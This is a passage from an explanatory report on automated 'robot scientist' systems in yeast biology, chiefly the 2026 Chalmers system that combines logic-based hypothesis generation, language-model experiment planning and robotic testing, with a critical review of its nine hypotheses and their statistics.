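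The other 72% of the findings are not necessarily false either. Cancer cells change over time, so two laboratories' MCF7 cells may differ. All the tests used one dose and two closely related procedures, whereas the original experiments varied. Some papers had also measured proteins, which do not always rise and fall with the RNA.

The software sometimes misread the papers too. People who checked the 43 repeatable statements could not find four of them in the original text. Two of the four claimed that silibinin, another plant compound, reduces the activity of a particular gene, and Eve's experiments supported both. The team presents these as lucky discoveries that began with a machine's mistake, in reply to the argument that machines cannot make lucky discoveries.

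Eve did not choose its own experiments in this study. The hypotheses came from the literature, and the results did not lead to new ones. Checking the 74 statements, only 0.2% of the total, took about 18 months, so checking the rest would require much more automation.

### A gene that prepares yeast for ethanol

Brunnsåker, Reder and colleagues (2023), in *High-throughput metabolomics for the design and validation of a diauxic shift model*, took ten regulatory genes from the 2019 model of the diauxic shift and studied what happened to the cell's small molecules when each was missing. Brunnsåker (2025), in *Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing*, concludes that YGR067C, a gene with no known function, probably has an indirect role in the tricarboxylic acid (TCA) cycle, a central part of respiration.

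Bjurström, Gower and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, testing only one gene, YGR067C. Human researchers hypothesised that during the diauxic shift YGR067C acts similarly to Adr1, a protein known to switch on respiratory genes. They based this partly on a zinc finger in the gene's protein that resembles Adr1's.

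Eve grew normal yeast and the deletion strain in medium with little glucose. The team took samples after 12 and 24 hours, before and after the yeast was expected to switch to consuming ethanol. Each well held only 80 microlitres, so the team combined the contents of 96 wells to get enough cells for one sample. They measured gene activity across the genome and as many small molecules as they could identify.

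At 12 hours, three groups of respiratory genes were less active in the deletion strain than in normal yeast, but at 24 hours there was little difference. Bjurström and colleagues therefore revised their hypothesis and proposed that YGR067C switches on the genes for using ethanol before the shift, while the cells still have glucose. The deletion strain also grew about 12% faster, which nobody had predicted. It may have saved energy by making fewer of the proteins needed for respiration.

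The computer models predicted poorly. YGR067C was not in the standard metabolic model, so the team could not delete it. Instead, they removed between five and 12 respiratory reactions at random, repeated this 500 times and averaged the results. LGEM+ predicted the direction of change in gene activity correctly only 2% of the time, and flux balance analysis about 20% of the time. As with BCY1, part of the problem was that the models lacked regulators. Bjurström and colleagues suggest connecting regulators to the metabolic model, as in the 2019 study.

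The finding about YGR067C is provisional. The team did not put the gene back to see whether normal behaviour returned, which is the usual way to rule out some other difference between the strains. They also did not measure glucose and ethanol in the cultures, so the two strains may have been at different stages when sampled. A difference in stage is unlikely to explain the main result. The deletion strain grew faster, so it should have run out of glucose sooner and switched on its respiratory genes earlier, which is the opposite of what happened.

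### Genesis

Genesis, the group's next machine, should make this kind of uncertainty about timing easier to avoid. In an ordinary closed culture, such as a well on one of Eve's plates, the cells change as their food runs out. If two strains contain different amounts of a molecule, the missing gene may be the cause, or one strain may be growing faster.

Genesis uses small vessels called chemostats, in which fresh medium flows in continuously and the culture flows out at the same rate. Once the culture settles down, its growth rate depends only on the flow:

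growth rate = flow rate ÷ volume of culture

For example, if a tenth of the culture leaves every hour, the cells must grow at 10% an hour to replace it. If they grow more slowly, their numbers fall, which leaves more food for each cell and speeds up growth. If they grow faster, they use up the food and slow down. An experimenter can therefore grow two strains at the same rate and compare what is inside them. King told Robohub that this control is important for understanding how the cells work internally.

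A steady culture is no use for studying the diauxic shift, because its food supply never changes. So each vessel in Genesis should also be able to run as a closed culture, or switch between the two modes during an experiment.

The vessels come from Vanderbilt University in the United States. According to Space Daily's *Wikswo and VIIBRE team on track to build third gen self driving*, King recruited John Wikswo in 2020 to adapt his MicroFormulator, a device that varies a drug's concentration over time in the wells of a plastic plate.

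Tiukova and colleagues plan to give Genesis about 1,000 chemostats, in 21 units of 48, and say that most biology laboratories have fewer than ten. Genesis would start 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day, using a freezer stock of about 20,000 yeast strains. Eve's measurements of growth had limited what the 2019 study could learn, so Genesis would also measure about 100 small molecules and the activity of about 6,000 genes. The group has already written software to run the mass spectrometer, which can analyse a sample in five seconds. At that speed, the planned 10,000 measurements a day would take about 14 hours.

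The group has built much less than this. In August 2024 it had 12 vessels working and still had to build the first full unit of 48, finish connecting the vessels to the mass spectrometer and add measurements of gene activity. That appears to be its latest published count. In April 2026 King told Robohub that the group was still trying to scale up its experiments, and the study of YGR067C, published a month earlier, used Eve. Gower's thesis, from May 2026, describes connecting LGEM+ to Genesis as future work, and there is no sign that Genesis has yet tested any of the program's 2,094 hypotheses.

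## How the 2026 Chalmers system works

Genesis was still unfinished when King's group built the system that Chalmers announced in September 2026, so the yeast grew in Eve. The new parts are mostly software. Logic programs and statistics produce hypotheses from existing data, language models plan experiments to test them, and robots carry out the plans.

Gower explains that the team designed the system around the laboratory equipment because that was the hardest part to change. The robots could add chemicals to yeast, follow its growth and measure small molecules inside the cells. The team therefore limited the system to one kind of hypothesis, that having more or less of an amino acid (a building block of proteins) inside the cell changes some trait, such as resistance to a harmful chemical.

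One of these hypotheses is that the amino acid arginine protects yeast from lithium. High concentrations of the salt lithium chloride severely slow yeast growth.

### The facts

The system starts from about 60,000 facts about yeast. They are written in Datalog, a simpler relative of the Prolog language used for Adam's model, and come from four public collections:

- The Saccharomyces Genome Database records the traits of deletion strains.
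- ChEBI gives standard names and categories for chemicals.
- STITCH lists which proteins interact with which chemicals.
- Yeast9, the successor to the Yeast8 model, describes metabolic reactions.

The trait records use terms from an ontology, a set of defined terms and the relationships between them. In the Ascomycete Phenotype Ontology (APO), for example, "resistance to chemicals" is a kind of "stress resistance". A record usually gives the type of mutant, the trait, how the trait changed (such as "decreased") and the type of experiment.

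Brunnsåker and colleagues kept only traits that their laboratory could test, and only facts from studies that had worked systematically through a set of mutants. The second restriction probably makes comparisons between strains fairer. If the database has no record that a strain is sensitive to lithium, the strain may be normal or may never have been tested, and systematic studies leave fewer strains untested.

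### From facts to rules

The next step uses inductive logic programming (ILP), the kind of machine learning behind the 2004 prototype. Suppose a database records who is whose parent and gives a few examples of grandparents. An ILP program could learn the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. In symbols, if B is the background knowledge and E is the set of examples, the program looks for a rule h such that:

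B and h together imply E

Brunnsåker lists three further conditions. B alone must not imply the examples, or the rule would be unnecessary. The rule must not contradict B, and it must not imply anything known to be false. With noisy biological data, researchers often relax these conditions and use statistics to judge the rules.

The Chalmers system uses a looser form of ILP that searches for descriptions shared by many deletion strains. The team ran it in a program called Aleph, with a simplified version of an algorithm called WARMR. The search works as follows:

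1. Start with a very general description that fits many strains.
2. Add one condition, such as decreased resistance to a chemical.
3. Count the strains that still fit, and discard the description if there are too few.
4. Add another condition to each remaining description, and repeat.

Adding a condition to a description can never increase the number of strains that fit it, so once a description fits too few strains, the program saves time by ignoring every longer version of it.

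The team also narrowed the search by starting it from the 25 genes with the most recorded traits. This keeps the number of possible rules manageable, but the search could miss a pattern that appears only among less-studied genes.

The rule about lithium looks like this:

```
Cells(A) :=
    ExhibitsPhenotype(A, Decreased Resistance, B, C),
    CompoundName(B, Lithium(+1)),
    Condition(C, Treatment: 0.1 M Lithium Chloride)
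```

A stands for the cells, B for a chemical and C for the experimental conditions. The rule describes cells that are less resistant to lithium than normal when the medium contains 0.1 molar lithium chloride.

The search produced 735 rules. When different rules described exactly the same strains, the software kept only the most detailed one. This left 390 rules for the next step.

A rule of this kind is not yet a hypothesis. The lithium rule, for example, identifies a group of strains but predicts nothing else about them.

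### From rules to hypotheses

To get predictions, the Chalmers team connected the rules to earlier measurements of the amounts of amino acids inside yeast strains with different genes deleted. The team used data for 4,678 of the strains measured in *Functional Metabolomics Describes the Yeast Biosynthetic Regulome* (Mülleder, Calvani and colleagues, 2016).

The software turned each rule into a yes-or-no question about every strain. It then fitted a formula for each amino acid. For arginine, the formula is:

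predicted arginine = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₉₀x₃₉₀

This is the same kind of formula that Eve used to predict drug activity, with rules in place of chemical structures. Each x is 1 if the strain fits the rule and 0 if it does not. Each w is the rule's weight, and b is the predicted value for a strain that fits none of the rules. The lithium rule has a negative weight for arginine, which means that strains sensitive to lithium tend to contain less arginine.

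The software chose the weights with a method called ElasticNet, which makes the following total as small as possible:

squared prediction errors + λ₁ × (sum of |w|) + λ₂ × (sum of w²)

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of two penalties. The first pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes rules that add little to the prediction. The second, also used in Eve's ridge regression, discourages extreme weights.

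The software fitted the formula ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the data, and averaged the weights. It then rescaled them so that the largest in magnitude was 1 or −1. The team dropped an amino acid if the predictions for the left-out strains were worse than guessing the average. Sixteen of the 20 standard amino acids remained.

Every remaining combination of a rule and an amino acid became a hypothesis if its weight was non-zero. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, about 31% of the 6,240 possible combinations. Many of the links may be weak, because a weight that is non-zero in only one of the ten rounds still has a non-zero average. Brunnsåker and colleagues call the hypotheses "independent", but each rule appears in about five of them on average.

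The hypotheses therefore come from the rules and the regression. The language models receive them afterwards and design the tests.

The old data show that low arginine and sensitivity to lithium tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other. Mülleder and colleagues found that more than a third of yeast's protein-coding genes affect how the cell makes amino acids, and that genes with similar functions have characteristic effects on amino acid levels. Strains sensitive to lithium may have lost genes with related functions, and the same loss could also lower arginine.

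The regression also assumes that the effects are linear, so each rule a strain fits changes its predicted arginine by a fixed amount, whatever other rules it fits. In a real cell, two defects might have a much larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest.

The other assumption is that the amount of an amino acid matters, not how quickly the cell makes and uses it. A cell may contain little arginine because it makes little, or because it makes plenty and uses it quickly, and a single measurement of the amount cannot distinguish between the two. Flux balance analysis, by contrast, calculates reaction rates and assumes that the amounts stay constant.

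### Turning the lithium hypothesis into a test

The original hypothesis was that less arginine makes yeast less resistant to lithium. The robots could add arginine to the medium but could not directly remove it from the cells. The team allowed only experiments that added an amino acid, so the system tested the reverse prediction, that more arginine makes yeast more resistant. It reversed three of its first seven hypotheses this way.

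The reversal is reasonable but not logically certain. A plant grows badly without enough water, but extra water does not help once it has enough. The same could be true of yeast and arginine, especially as the experiments used a strain that can make its own amino acids. The strain lacks only one gene, HO, and this makes no difference in these conditions, so the strain serves as normal yeast.

Unlike Adam, the 2026 system uses the same yeast throughout and changes only the conditions. It does not test the deletion strains that suggested the hypothesis, so even if arginine fails to protect normal yeast from lithium, it might still protect a strain that is short of arginine.

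Narrowing the lithium hypothesis in the way Gower narrows the one about caffeine gives these steps:

| Step | Statement |
|---|---|
| Rule | Some deletion strains are less resistant to lithium |
| Rule with regression | These strains tend to contain less arginine |
| Reversed hypothesis | More arginine inside the cells makes yeast more resistant to lithium |
| First testable part | Adding arginine to the medium increases the amount inside the cells |
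| Second testable part | Adding arginine to the medium improves growth in 100 millimolar lithium chloride, relative to its effect without lithium |

Both testable parts are necessary. If yeast does not take up the extra arginine, its growth is little evidence of what arginine does inside the cell. If growth improves anyway, the cell may have converted the arginine into something else that protects it.

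The team also had to define what it means for one thing to imply another. In ordinary logic, "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false. This means that it counts as true if A never happens, which is no use for planning an experiment. Brunnsåker and colleagues give "A implies B" a stronger meaning with two required parts and an optional third:

- If the experimenter brings about A, B follows.
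- If the experimenter does not bring about A, B does not follow.
- If the experimenter uses a negative control instead, B does not follow (optional).

For lithium, A is a higher level of arginine in the cells, and B is greater resistance to lithium. Gower adds that B must come later than A. The definition is specific to this kind of experiment, and the team expects other fields to need different ones. The team leaves how large or consistent an effect has to be to the statistical analysis rather than defining it.

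### Planning the experiment

The system uses three agents, each a large language model with a defined task, context and output format. All three use the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was about two years old when Chalmers announced the system.

The first agent receives the hypothesis along with standard information about the background, the laboratory's methods and the limits of its equipment. It produces an explanation of the hypothesis and a basic plan for testing it.

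The system chooses the negative control from the amino acids whose weight for the rule is zero. For lithium it chose alanine. If arginine helps yeast resist lithium and alanine does not, the effect is probably specific to arginine and not a general benefit of extra amino acids. But a zero weight means only that the regression found no useful link in the old data, so alanine could still affect growth.

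The system then generates several versions of the explanation and plan from the same information. The second agent chooses the best one, based on its relevance to yeast biology, its safety and how well it follows the instructions. A person checks the safety of the chosen plan before it goes any further.

The third agent converts the plan into JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read. The fields contain details such as the chemicals and their concentrations. The software checks the file against the original hypothesis and laboratory information. If the file fails any check, the agent generates it again, up to three times. Checks like these can catch a clear mismatch, such as the wrong chemical, but are less able to judge whether the experiment is a good one.

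According to Gower, dividing the work among several agents made the results more reliable. *Automated Generative Experimental Design via Relational Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, a poster by the same team, describes the logical hypotheses as a scaffold that reduces false or incoherent output from the language model. The agents receive a research question and only have to come up with a way to test it.

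### Growing the yeast and measuring its contents

Ordinary software takes over once the JSON file is ready. A program called PLAID assigns each culture to a well. Another program calculates how much of each stock solution the liquid-handling robot should draw up and where it should dispense it. The basic medium contains sugar and other nutrients but no amino acids, so the experiment controls how much arginine the yeast gets from outside.

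The caffeine experiment followed the usual design. Its eight groups of yeast received no added amino acid, a low dose of arginine, a high dose of arginine, or alanine, each with and without caffeine. The design allows about ten separate cultures per group.

Eve grows the cultures for 20 hours and repeatedly measures how cloudy they are. Software writes Eve's instructions for each run from settings such as the growing time. The robots then prepare the cells for chemical analysis:

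1. A liquid-handling robot mixes each sample with an equal volume of methanol at −80°C, which stops the cell's reactions.
2. A centrifuge spins the cells to the bottom, and the robot discards the liquid.
3. Another robot adds very hot ethanol and shakes the plate for two minutes, which releases small molecules from the cells.
4. A filter removes the remaining solid material.

The first step has to be quick because cells can use up or convert small molecules during a delay. Discarding the liquid also matters in the lithium test because the medium contains added arginine, and leaving it in the sample would make it hard to tell how much arginine had entered the cells.

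The system uses metabolomics, the measurement of many of the small molecules in cells at once. Its mass spectrometer gives molecules an electric charge and measures their mass relative to that charge. Different molecules can have the same mass, so the instrument also measures how easily they move through a gas. A compact molecule usually moves faster than a more spread-out one of the same mass. The software compares both measurements with a reference library to identify the molecules.

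AutonoMS, a program introduced by Reder, Bjurström and colleagues (2024), runs this stage. Mass spectrometry often needs a lot of manual work, even in laboratories that have automated their other equipment. AutonoMS controls sample injection, collects the data and identifies the molecules. It can start from a file that describes the experiment, so another program can request a run.

The instrument's sensitivity can drift during a long run. The Chalmers software therefore randomizes the sample order and regularly includes a standard yeast extract, whose readings should stay the same. Software uses these readings to correct the others. The standard extract made up 336 of the study's 976 injections.

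Brunnsåker notes that mass spectrometry misses many small molecules, so a compound may be present even if the instrument does not detect it. The system also takes samples only at the end of the 20 hours, so it can measure how much arginine the cells contain then, but not how quickly they took it up or used it.

### Testing for an interaction

The software first removes wells with very unusual growth, subtracts the background reading and smooths the growth curves. It then calculates the area under each curve (AUC).

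The lithium test is mainly meant to show whether arginine changes the effect of lithium, much as Adam tested whether a nutrient affected two strains differently. The interaction effect is the part of a combined effect that the separate effects do not account for.

Suppose the average AUCs are as follows. The figures are made up for illustration.

| Medium | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 100 |
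| 5 millimolar arginine | 90 |
| Lithium | 20 |
| Lithium and 5 millimolar arginine | 27 |

Arginine alone reduces growth to 90% of normal, and lithium alone reduces it to 20%. If the two acted independently, growth with both would be 90% of 20%, or 18%. The measured growth is 27%, which is 50% higher than expected, so the interaction is positive.

The software estimates the interaction with a statistical model. In outline, the model is:

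log(AUC) = b₀ + b₁L + b₂a + b₃(L × a) + b₄N + b₅(L × N)

L is 1 if the well contains lithium and 0 if it does not, a is the concentration of arginine, and N is 1 for wells with the negative control. b₃ is the interaction between lithium and arginine, and b₅ is the corresponding interaction for the negative control. Because of the logarithm, independent effects multiply, as they did in the example. The interaction there is about 8.4% per millimolar of arginine.

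An interaction can be positive even when adding the second chemical slows the yeast's growth. If the AUC with both chemicals were 19, it would be higher than the expected 18 but lower than the 20 with lithium alone. Arginine would still slow growth in the presence of lithium, but less than expected. This is important when the added substance is itself toxic.

The software uses a bootstrap to estimate how certain the results are. It draws a new set of measurements at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and fits the model again. It does this 5,000 times to measure how much the estimated interaction varies. The team treats an effect as statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05.

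The method has two weaknesses. It estimates the interactions for arginine and the negative control separately, but Brunnsåker and colleagues do not describe a test of whether the two interactions differ. Each hypothesis also has its own plate, so the repeats measure how much cultures vary within an experiment but not how much the result would change if the team repeated the whole experiment.

A separate test checks whether the added amino acid built up inside the cells, using only cultures without the harmful chemical. For lithium, this shows whether yeast normally takes up extra arginine, but not whether lithium interferes with the uptake. Arginine levels inside the cells rose at the higher arginine dose, but this made little difference to lithium resistance.

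### Recording the results for later hypotheses

The system stores its hypotheses, plans and results, including failed predictions, as linked items in a graph database, so a researcher can trace a growth curve back to the plan, the hypothesis and the original rule. The database also holds every language model prompt and response.

King's group had tried a similar approach with Adam. In *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (2011), King, Liakata and colleagues divided Adam's work into 9,312 linked units, nested up to ten levels deep. One path led from the whole investigation down to a single culture of yeast without the gene YER152C, grown with added lysine. The team used these records to find comparable cultures, then reused Adam's measurements to compare their growth rates. It used the results to test flux balance models, which failed to predict the differences. Neither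 study needed new laboratory experiments.

APO describes how a mutant differs from normal yeast, but the lithium hypothesis compares the same yeast in different conditions. The team therefore added terms to the 2026 database for "organism states", which can combine genes, traits and the amounts of chemicals inside the cell. For example, one state might be yeast with more arginine than usual, and another might be yeast with greater resistance to lithium. The hypothesis is that the first state implies the second.

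The database stores these statements in description logic, a restricted form of logic for defining categories and relationships, which makes them less ambiguous than English sentences. The new terms are still a practical first version, and Brunnsåker and colleagues did not formally test how well they cover the hypotheses biologists might want to record.

Before running an experiment, the system can send an ASK query to check whether the database holds relevant data. If the answer is yes, a SELECT query retrieves the data. If it is no, the system plans a new experiment. The team used these queries to find existing measurements for the hypothesis about proline and formic acid. For a different kind of hypothesis or experiment, people would have to write new queries and new instructions for converting the data.

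The software can also use the results to form a new hypothesis. It looks for molecules whose levels inside stressed cells are linked to better or worse growth, ranks them, and bases a new rule on the highest-ranked one that the laboratory has in stock. The system tried this once, after an experiment with formic acid, and put the new rule through the same process.

This only partly closes the loop. Brunnsåker writes that the system "does not explicitly update its own models", so the result of the lithium test did not change the original rules or their weights. The system could record that its prediction had failed, but it did not use the failure to improve its other 1,932 hypotheses.

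## What the 2026 experiments found

The Chalmers team tested eight hypotheses in the laboratory and checked a ninth against stored data. Three of the nine correctly predicted whether yeast would become more or less resistant to a harmful chemical, and also passed a comparison with a negative control. Only one of the three, about arginine and caffeine, was also right in its assumption that the added compound would build up inside the cells.

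### The nine hypotheses

These counts are a new tally of the results Brunnsåker and colleagues published. The table gives each prediction as the team tested it. For hypotheses 1, 4 and 6, this is the reverse of the original prediction.

| | Prediction | Observed effect on resistance | Did the added compound build up in the cells? | Was the effect specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arginine lowers resistance to caffeine | Lower, as predicted | Yes | Yes |
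| 2 | Glutamate lowers resistance to spermine | Lower, as predicted | No clear rise | Yes |
| 3 | Glutamate lowers resistance to formic acid | Higher, the opposite | No clear rise | No |
| 4 | Glutamine raises resistance to acetic acid | Lower, the opposite | No clear rise | No |
| 5 | Lysine lowers resistance to a high concentration of sucrose | Higher, the opposite | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Arginine raises resistance to lithium | Little change | Yes | No |
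| 7 | Proline raises resistance to lactic acid | Little change | Yes | No |
| 8 | Aminoadipate raises resistance to formic acid | Higher, as predicted | No, it fell | Yes |
| 9 | Proline lowers resistance to formic acid | No clear change | No clear rise | No |

The first seven hypotheses came from the rules and the regression. Hypothesis 8 came from the results of an earlier experiment, and for hypothesis 9 the team reused measurements from the experiment on hypothesis 8.

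The journal paper's table is inconsistent with its text on hypotheses 3 and 4, and the table above follows the text. For hypothesis 3, the paper's table shows a predicted rise in resistance and an observed fall. But the hypothesis was that glutamate lowers resistance, and the text reports a rise of 9.5% per millimolar, "not in the predicted direction". The two signs in the paper's table are almost certainly swapped, and the prediction failed either way. For hypothesis 4, the paper's table shows a build-up of glutamine, but the text reports no significant build-up.

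The experiments found a clear effect on resistance for six of the nine hypotheses. Three effects went in the predicted direction and three in the opposite direction, which is the average result expected from guessing. Six results are too few to judge the method, but they provide no evidence that the old data can predict whether a compound will help or harm.

### Arginine makes caffeine more harmful

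The caffeine experiment was the most successful. Caffeine alone reduced the area under the growth curve by 53.4%, while arginine alone reduced it by only 2.5% per millimolar. The interaction between the two reduced it by a further 19.0% per millimolar (P < 0.001).

These percentages compound. At 5 millimolar, arginine alone should leave about 88% of normal growth, and caffeine alone leaves about 47%. If their effects were independent, the two together would leave about 41%. With the interaction, the model gives about 14%, according to a new calculation from the published figures.

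The negative control, alanine, also made caffeine more harmful, by 31.6% at 5 millimolar, compared with about 65% for arginine at the same dose. Brunnsåker and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to arginine. A safer conclusion is that both amino acids make caffeine more harmful and that arginine probably has a much larger effect, especially as the team did not report a direct test of the difference.

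The higher dose of arginine also increased the amount inside the cells, so this is the only hypothesis for which every part of the prediction held. However, a figure in Brunnsåker's thesis shows that the experiment used just two doses, 0.1 and 5 millimolar. The "per millimolar" value therefore depends almost entirely on the higher dose, and it may not hold at 1 or 2 millimolar.

Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that the explanation involves TORC1, a group of proteins that controls growth in response to nutrients. Caffeine inhibits TORC1, and earlier studies had linked arginine to its activity. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment did not measure TORC1. Amino acids also generally activate TORC1, so in the simplest version of this explanation, arginine should counteract caffeine. The team would need to explain why it did the opposite.

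### Glutamate makes spermine more harmful

Spermine is a small molecule that cells make and use, but too much of it slows yeast growth. The system predicted that glutamate would make yeast less resistant to spermine. Glutamate alone had no significant effect on growth, but it made 1 millimolar spermine more harmful, by 4.6% per millimolar of glutamate (P below 0.01). At 10 millimolar glutamate, this compounds to about 38%.

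Alanine had the opposite effect, improving growth with spermine by 45.5% at the same dose. The two amino acids differed more clearly here than in the caffeine experiment, where both made growth worse.

Glutamate did not build up inside the cells, so strictly speaking the experiment did not test the original hypothesis. Brunnsåker and colleagues think the cells may have converted the glutamate into another molecule that caused the effect. Glutamate levels might also have risen and fallen again before the robots took their only samples, after 20 hours.

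Alanine provides some indirect support for the original hypothesis. It significantly reduced the amount of glutamate in the cells and made yeast more resistant to spermine, as expected if glutamate inside the cell is harmful in the presence of spermine. Similarly, in the lithium experiment, arginine did not protect yeast, but alanine lowered the cells' arginine and made them less resistant to lithium, as the original lithium hypothesis predicted. Alanine could have acted in some other way in both cases, and the team measured the drops in glutamate and arginine only in cultures without spermine or lithium. Still, the two results suggest that adding one amino acid could be a way to test hypotheses about having less of another, which the robots could not remove directly.

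### Lysine protects yeast from too much sugar

A very concentrated sugar solution draws water out of cells. The system predicted that lysine would make yeast less resistant to this stress, which the team created with 30% sucrose. Instead, lysine improved growth in sucrose by 8.9% per millimolar (P < 0.001), or about 135% at 10 millimolar. Valine, the control, improved growth by 22.5% at that dose. Lysine levels inside the cells rose at the highest dose.

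Lysine's effect is one of the best supported in the study, even though the prediction was wrong. The team raised the lysine level, and lysine had a much larger effect than valine, so the usual explanations for a failed prediction do not apply.

The likely problem is that the hypothesis came from a correlation. Deletion strains that were sensitive to concentrated sugar tended to contain more lysine, but they might have accumulated it because it protects them. Earlier research found that yeast under this kind of stress reduces the activity of lysine-related genes, but Brunnsåker and colleagues note that little direct evidence shows what lysine does for the cell in these conditions.

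### From formic acid to aminoadipate

The one hypothesis that came from the system's own results began with the failed prediction about glutamate and formic acid. Glutamate improved growth in the acid, but the negative control improved it far more, by 486% at 10 millimolar, almost cancelling the acid's effect.

The software ranked the molecules inside the cells by how well they predicted growth in formic acid. The highest-ranked molecule in stock was aminoadipate, which also takes part in the reaction Adam linked to the gene YER152C. The system generated the hypothesis that aminoadipate would make yeast more resistant to formic acid, and the team ran the experiment.

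The paper gives the source of this hypothesis as hypothesis 3 in the main text, but as hypothesis 4 in a note to its table and a figure caption. The main text must be right, because the software analysed cultures treated with formic acid and hypothesis 4 was about acetic acid.

It is also unclear which amino acid was the control in the first formic acid experiment. The journal article calls it alanine, but the figure in Brunnsåker's thesis, which comes from the earlier manuscript, mostly labels it arginine, with alanine in one place. This matters because pure arginine is a base, so an equal concentration of it could neutralise much of the formic acid before the acid harmed the yeast, though arginine's hydrochloride salt would not. Alanine is close to neutral, so any protective effect would need a different explanation.

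The answer also affects how much to trust the ranking that produced aminoadipate. The software learned from only about 40 cultures with formic acid, in four groups with different supplements. The control group grew much better than the others, so any molecule that happened to be more or less common in that group could look important. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore came almost entirely from the new experiment, although this doesn't make aminoadipate a bad guess.

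In that experiment, the interaction between aminoadipate and formic acid was positive, at 7% per millimolar (P below 0.05). Brunnsåker and colleagues call this a "partial rescue" and conclude that it confirms the hypothesis. They acknowledge that both substances are highly toxic to yeast on their own, which makes the result hard to interpret.

A positive interaction alone does not show that aminoadipate helped yeast exposed to formic acid. According to a new calculation, it improved their growth only if aminoadipate by itself reduces growth by less than about 6.5% per millimolar. If it reduces growth by more than that, the cultures with both substances grew worse than those with formic acid alone, and calling the effect a "rescue" is misleading.

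There could also be a floor effect, which the team calls saturation. Suppose, with invented figures, that formic acid leaves 5% of normal growth and aminoadipate leaves 20%. If their effects were independent, the two together would leave 1%. If the instrument cannot reliably measure growth below 2%, the cultures will seem to have grown twice as well as expected, and the software will report a positive interaction even if aminoadipate gave no protection.

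The paper's table also shows that the amount of aminoadipate inside the cells fell when the team added more, which complicates the hypothesis that more aminoadipate in the cells would protect them. The text does not discuss this result.

The aminoadipate claim became more prominent across versions of the paper. The abstract of an earlier version, *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, presents hypothesis refinement as a proof of concept and does not mention aminoadipate. The abstract of the retitled preprint by Brunnsåker and colleagues lists the partial rescue among its novel findings. The discussion in the journal article states that the team has shown for the first time that aminoadipate "confers resistance" to formic acid. "Proof of concept" was the best description, because the system completed a loop from data to a new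 hypothesis to a new experiment, but the biological result is the weakest of the three successes.

### The negative controls were not neutral

A zero weight in the regression was a poor sign that an amino acid would have no effect. In at least six of the seven original experiments, the control had a statistically significant interaction with the chemical. The table compares the interactions at equal doses. The percentages for the tested amino acids were calculated for this report from the published "per millimolar" figures.

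| Harmful chemical | Tested amino acid | Negative control | Dose of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | Arginine, −65% | Alanine, −32% | 5 millimolar |
| Spermine | Glutamate, −38% | Alanine, +46% | 10 millimolar |
| Formic acid | Glutamate, +148% | Alanine (or arginine), +486% | 10 millimolar |
| Acetic acid | Glutamine, −36% | Leucine, −37% | 10 millimolar |
| Sucrose | Lysine, +135% | Valine, +23% | 10 millimolar |
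| Lithium | Arginine, little effect | Alanine, −16% | 5 millimolar |

In the seventh experiment, with lactic acid, alanine reduced growth by 38.6% at 20 millimolar, but the paper does not make clear whether this was an interaction or the effect of alanine alone.

By comparison, the tested amino acids had significant interactions in five of the seven experiments. So the amino acids that the regression linked to a chemical were no more likely to affect resistance than the ones it did not. Seven experiments are too few to settle the question, and the effect sizes varied a lot, but the results give little reason to think that the regression identified the right amino acids. Adding amino acids may often change how yeast copes with stress, particularly in a medium that otherwise contains none.

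"Specific" in these results therefore means only that the tested amino acid and the control had different effects. The tested amino acid had a larger effect than the control in the caffeine and sucrose experiments and the opposite effect in the spermine experiment, but the control had some effect in all three. A better design would compare each tested amino acid with several others to show whether its effect is outside the usual range.

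The controls were still useful. Without the leucine control, the effect on acetic acid would have looked like a real discovery about glutamine, although in the wrong direction.

### Repeats, plates and statistical tests

The paper gives the number of repeats per condition as "up to 10" in one place and "a minimum of 10" in another. Both can be roughly true. The team analysed 640 samples from yeast cultures, which matches eight plates with eight groups of ten. Some conditions, such as yeast with nothing added, appeared on several plates and so had more than ten repeats in total.

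Ten cultures are enough to detect effects as large as the one with caffeine. The use of only one plate per hypothesis is a greater concern. If the caffeine solution had been made slightly too strong, it would have affected every culture on the plate, and only more plates on different days could reveal the error. None of the interactions that the team presents as new has a check of this kind, though a few other results do. The build-up of arginine, for example, appeared on both the caffeine plate and the lithium plate.

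Brunnsåker and colleagues do not mention any correction for testing several hypotheses. Applying the Bonferroni correction to the eight main interactions would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. The paper mostly gives P values as ranges, but these are enough for a rough check:

| Interaction | Published P value | Passes the stricter threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine and caffeine | Below 0.001 | Yes |
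| Lysine and sucrose | Below 0.001 | Yes |
| Glutamate and formic acid | Below 0.001 | Yes |
| Glutamate and spermine | Below 0.01 | Possibly |
| Glutamine and acetic acid | Below 0.05 | Probably not |
| Aminoadipate and formic acid | Below 0.05 | Probably not |

Of the three successful predictions, only the one about caffeine certainly passes a strict correction for multiple testing. The spermine result would also pass the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Six significant results out of eight are far more than chance would produce, so most of the interactions are probably real effects on these plates. The correction matters most for aminoadipate, for which the other evidence is also weak.

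Brunnsåker and colleagues overstate how clearly the cells' chemical profiles differed between groups. They used a method that looks for combinations of molecules that separate the groups, then tested whether it could assign samples to the right one. They describe the separation as clear and the reliability as high, but the figure in Brunnsåker's thesis gives scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.62 for three experiments, where 1 is perfect and random guessing among eight groups would score about 0.12. The cells' chemistry had clearly changed, but the method often confused one group with another.

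Nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of any of these experiments. Repeating the test of arginine with caffeine would be fairly easy, because it requires only a common yeast strain, two inexpensive chemicals and an instrument that measures growth. Other researchers can also check the analysis without growing any yeast. Brunnsåker and colleagues put about 24 gigabytes of data online in September 2025, including the raw mass spectrometer output, and the journal article links to the code.

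### Are these new biological discoveries?

The Chalmers announcement is headlined "AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries", but Wik's article does not name any of the discoveries or explain that they concern how amino acids and related compounds change the growth of yeast exposed to chemicals such as caffeine. Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, told Wik that the system "actively generates new scientific knowledge" and is not just a tool to help people make decisions.

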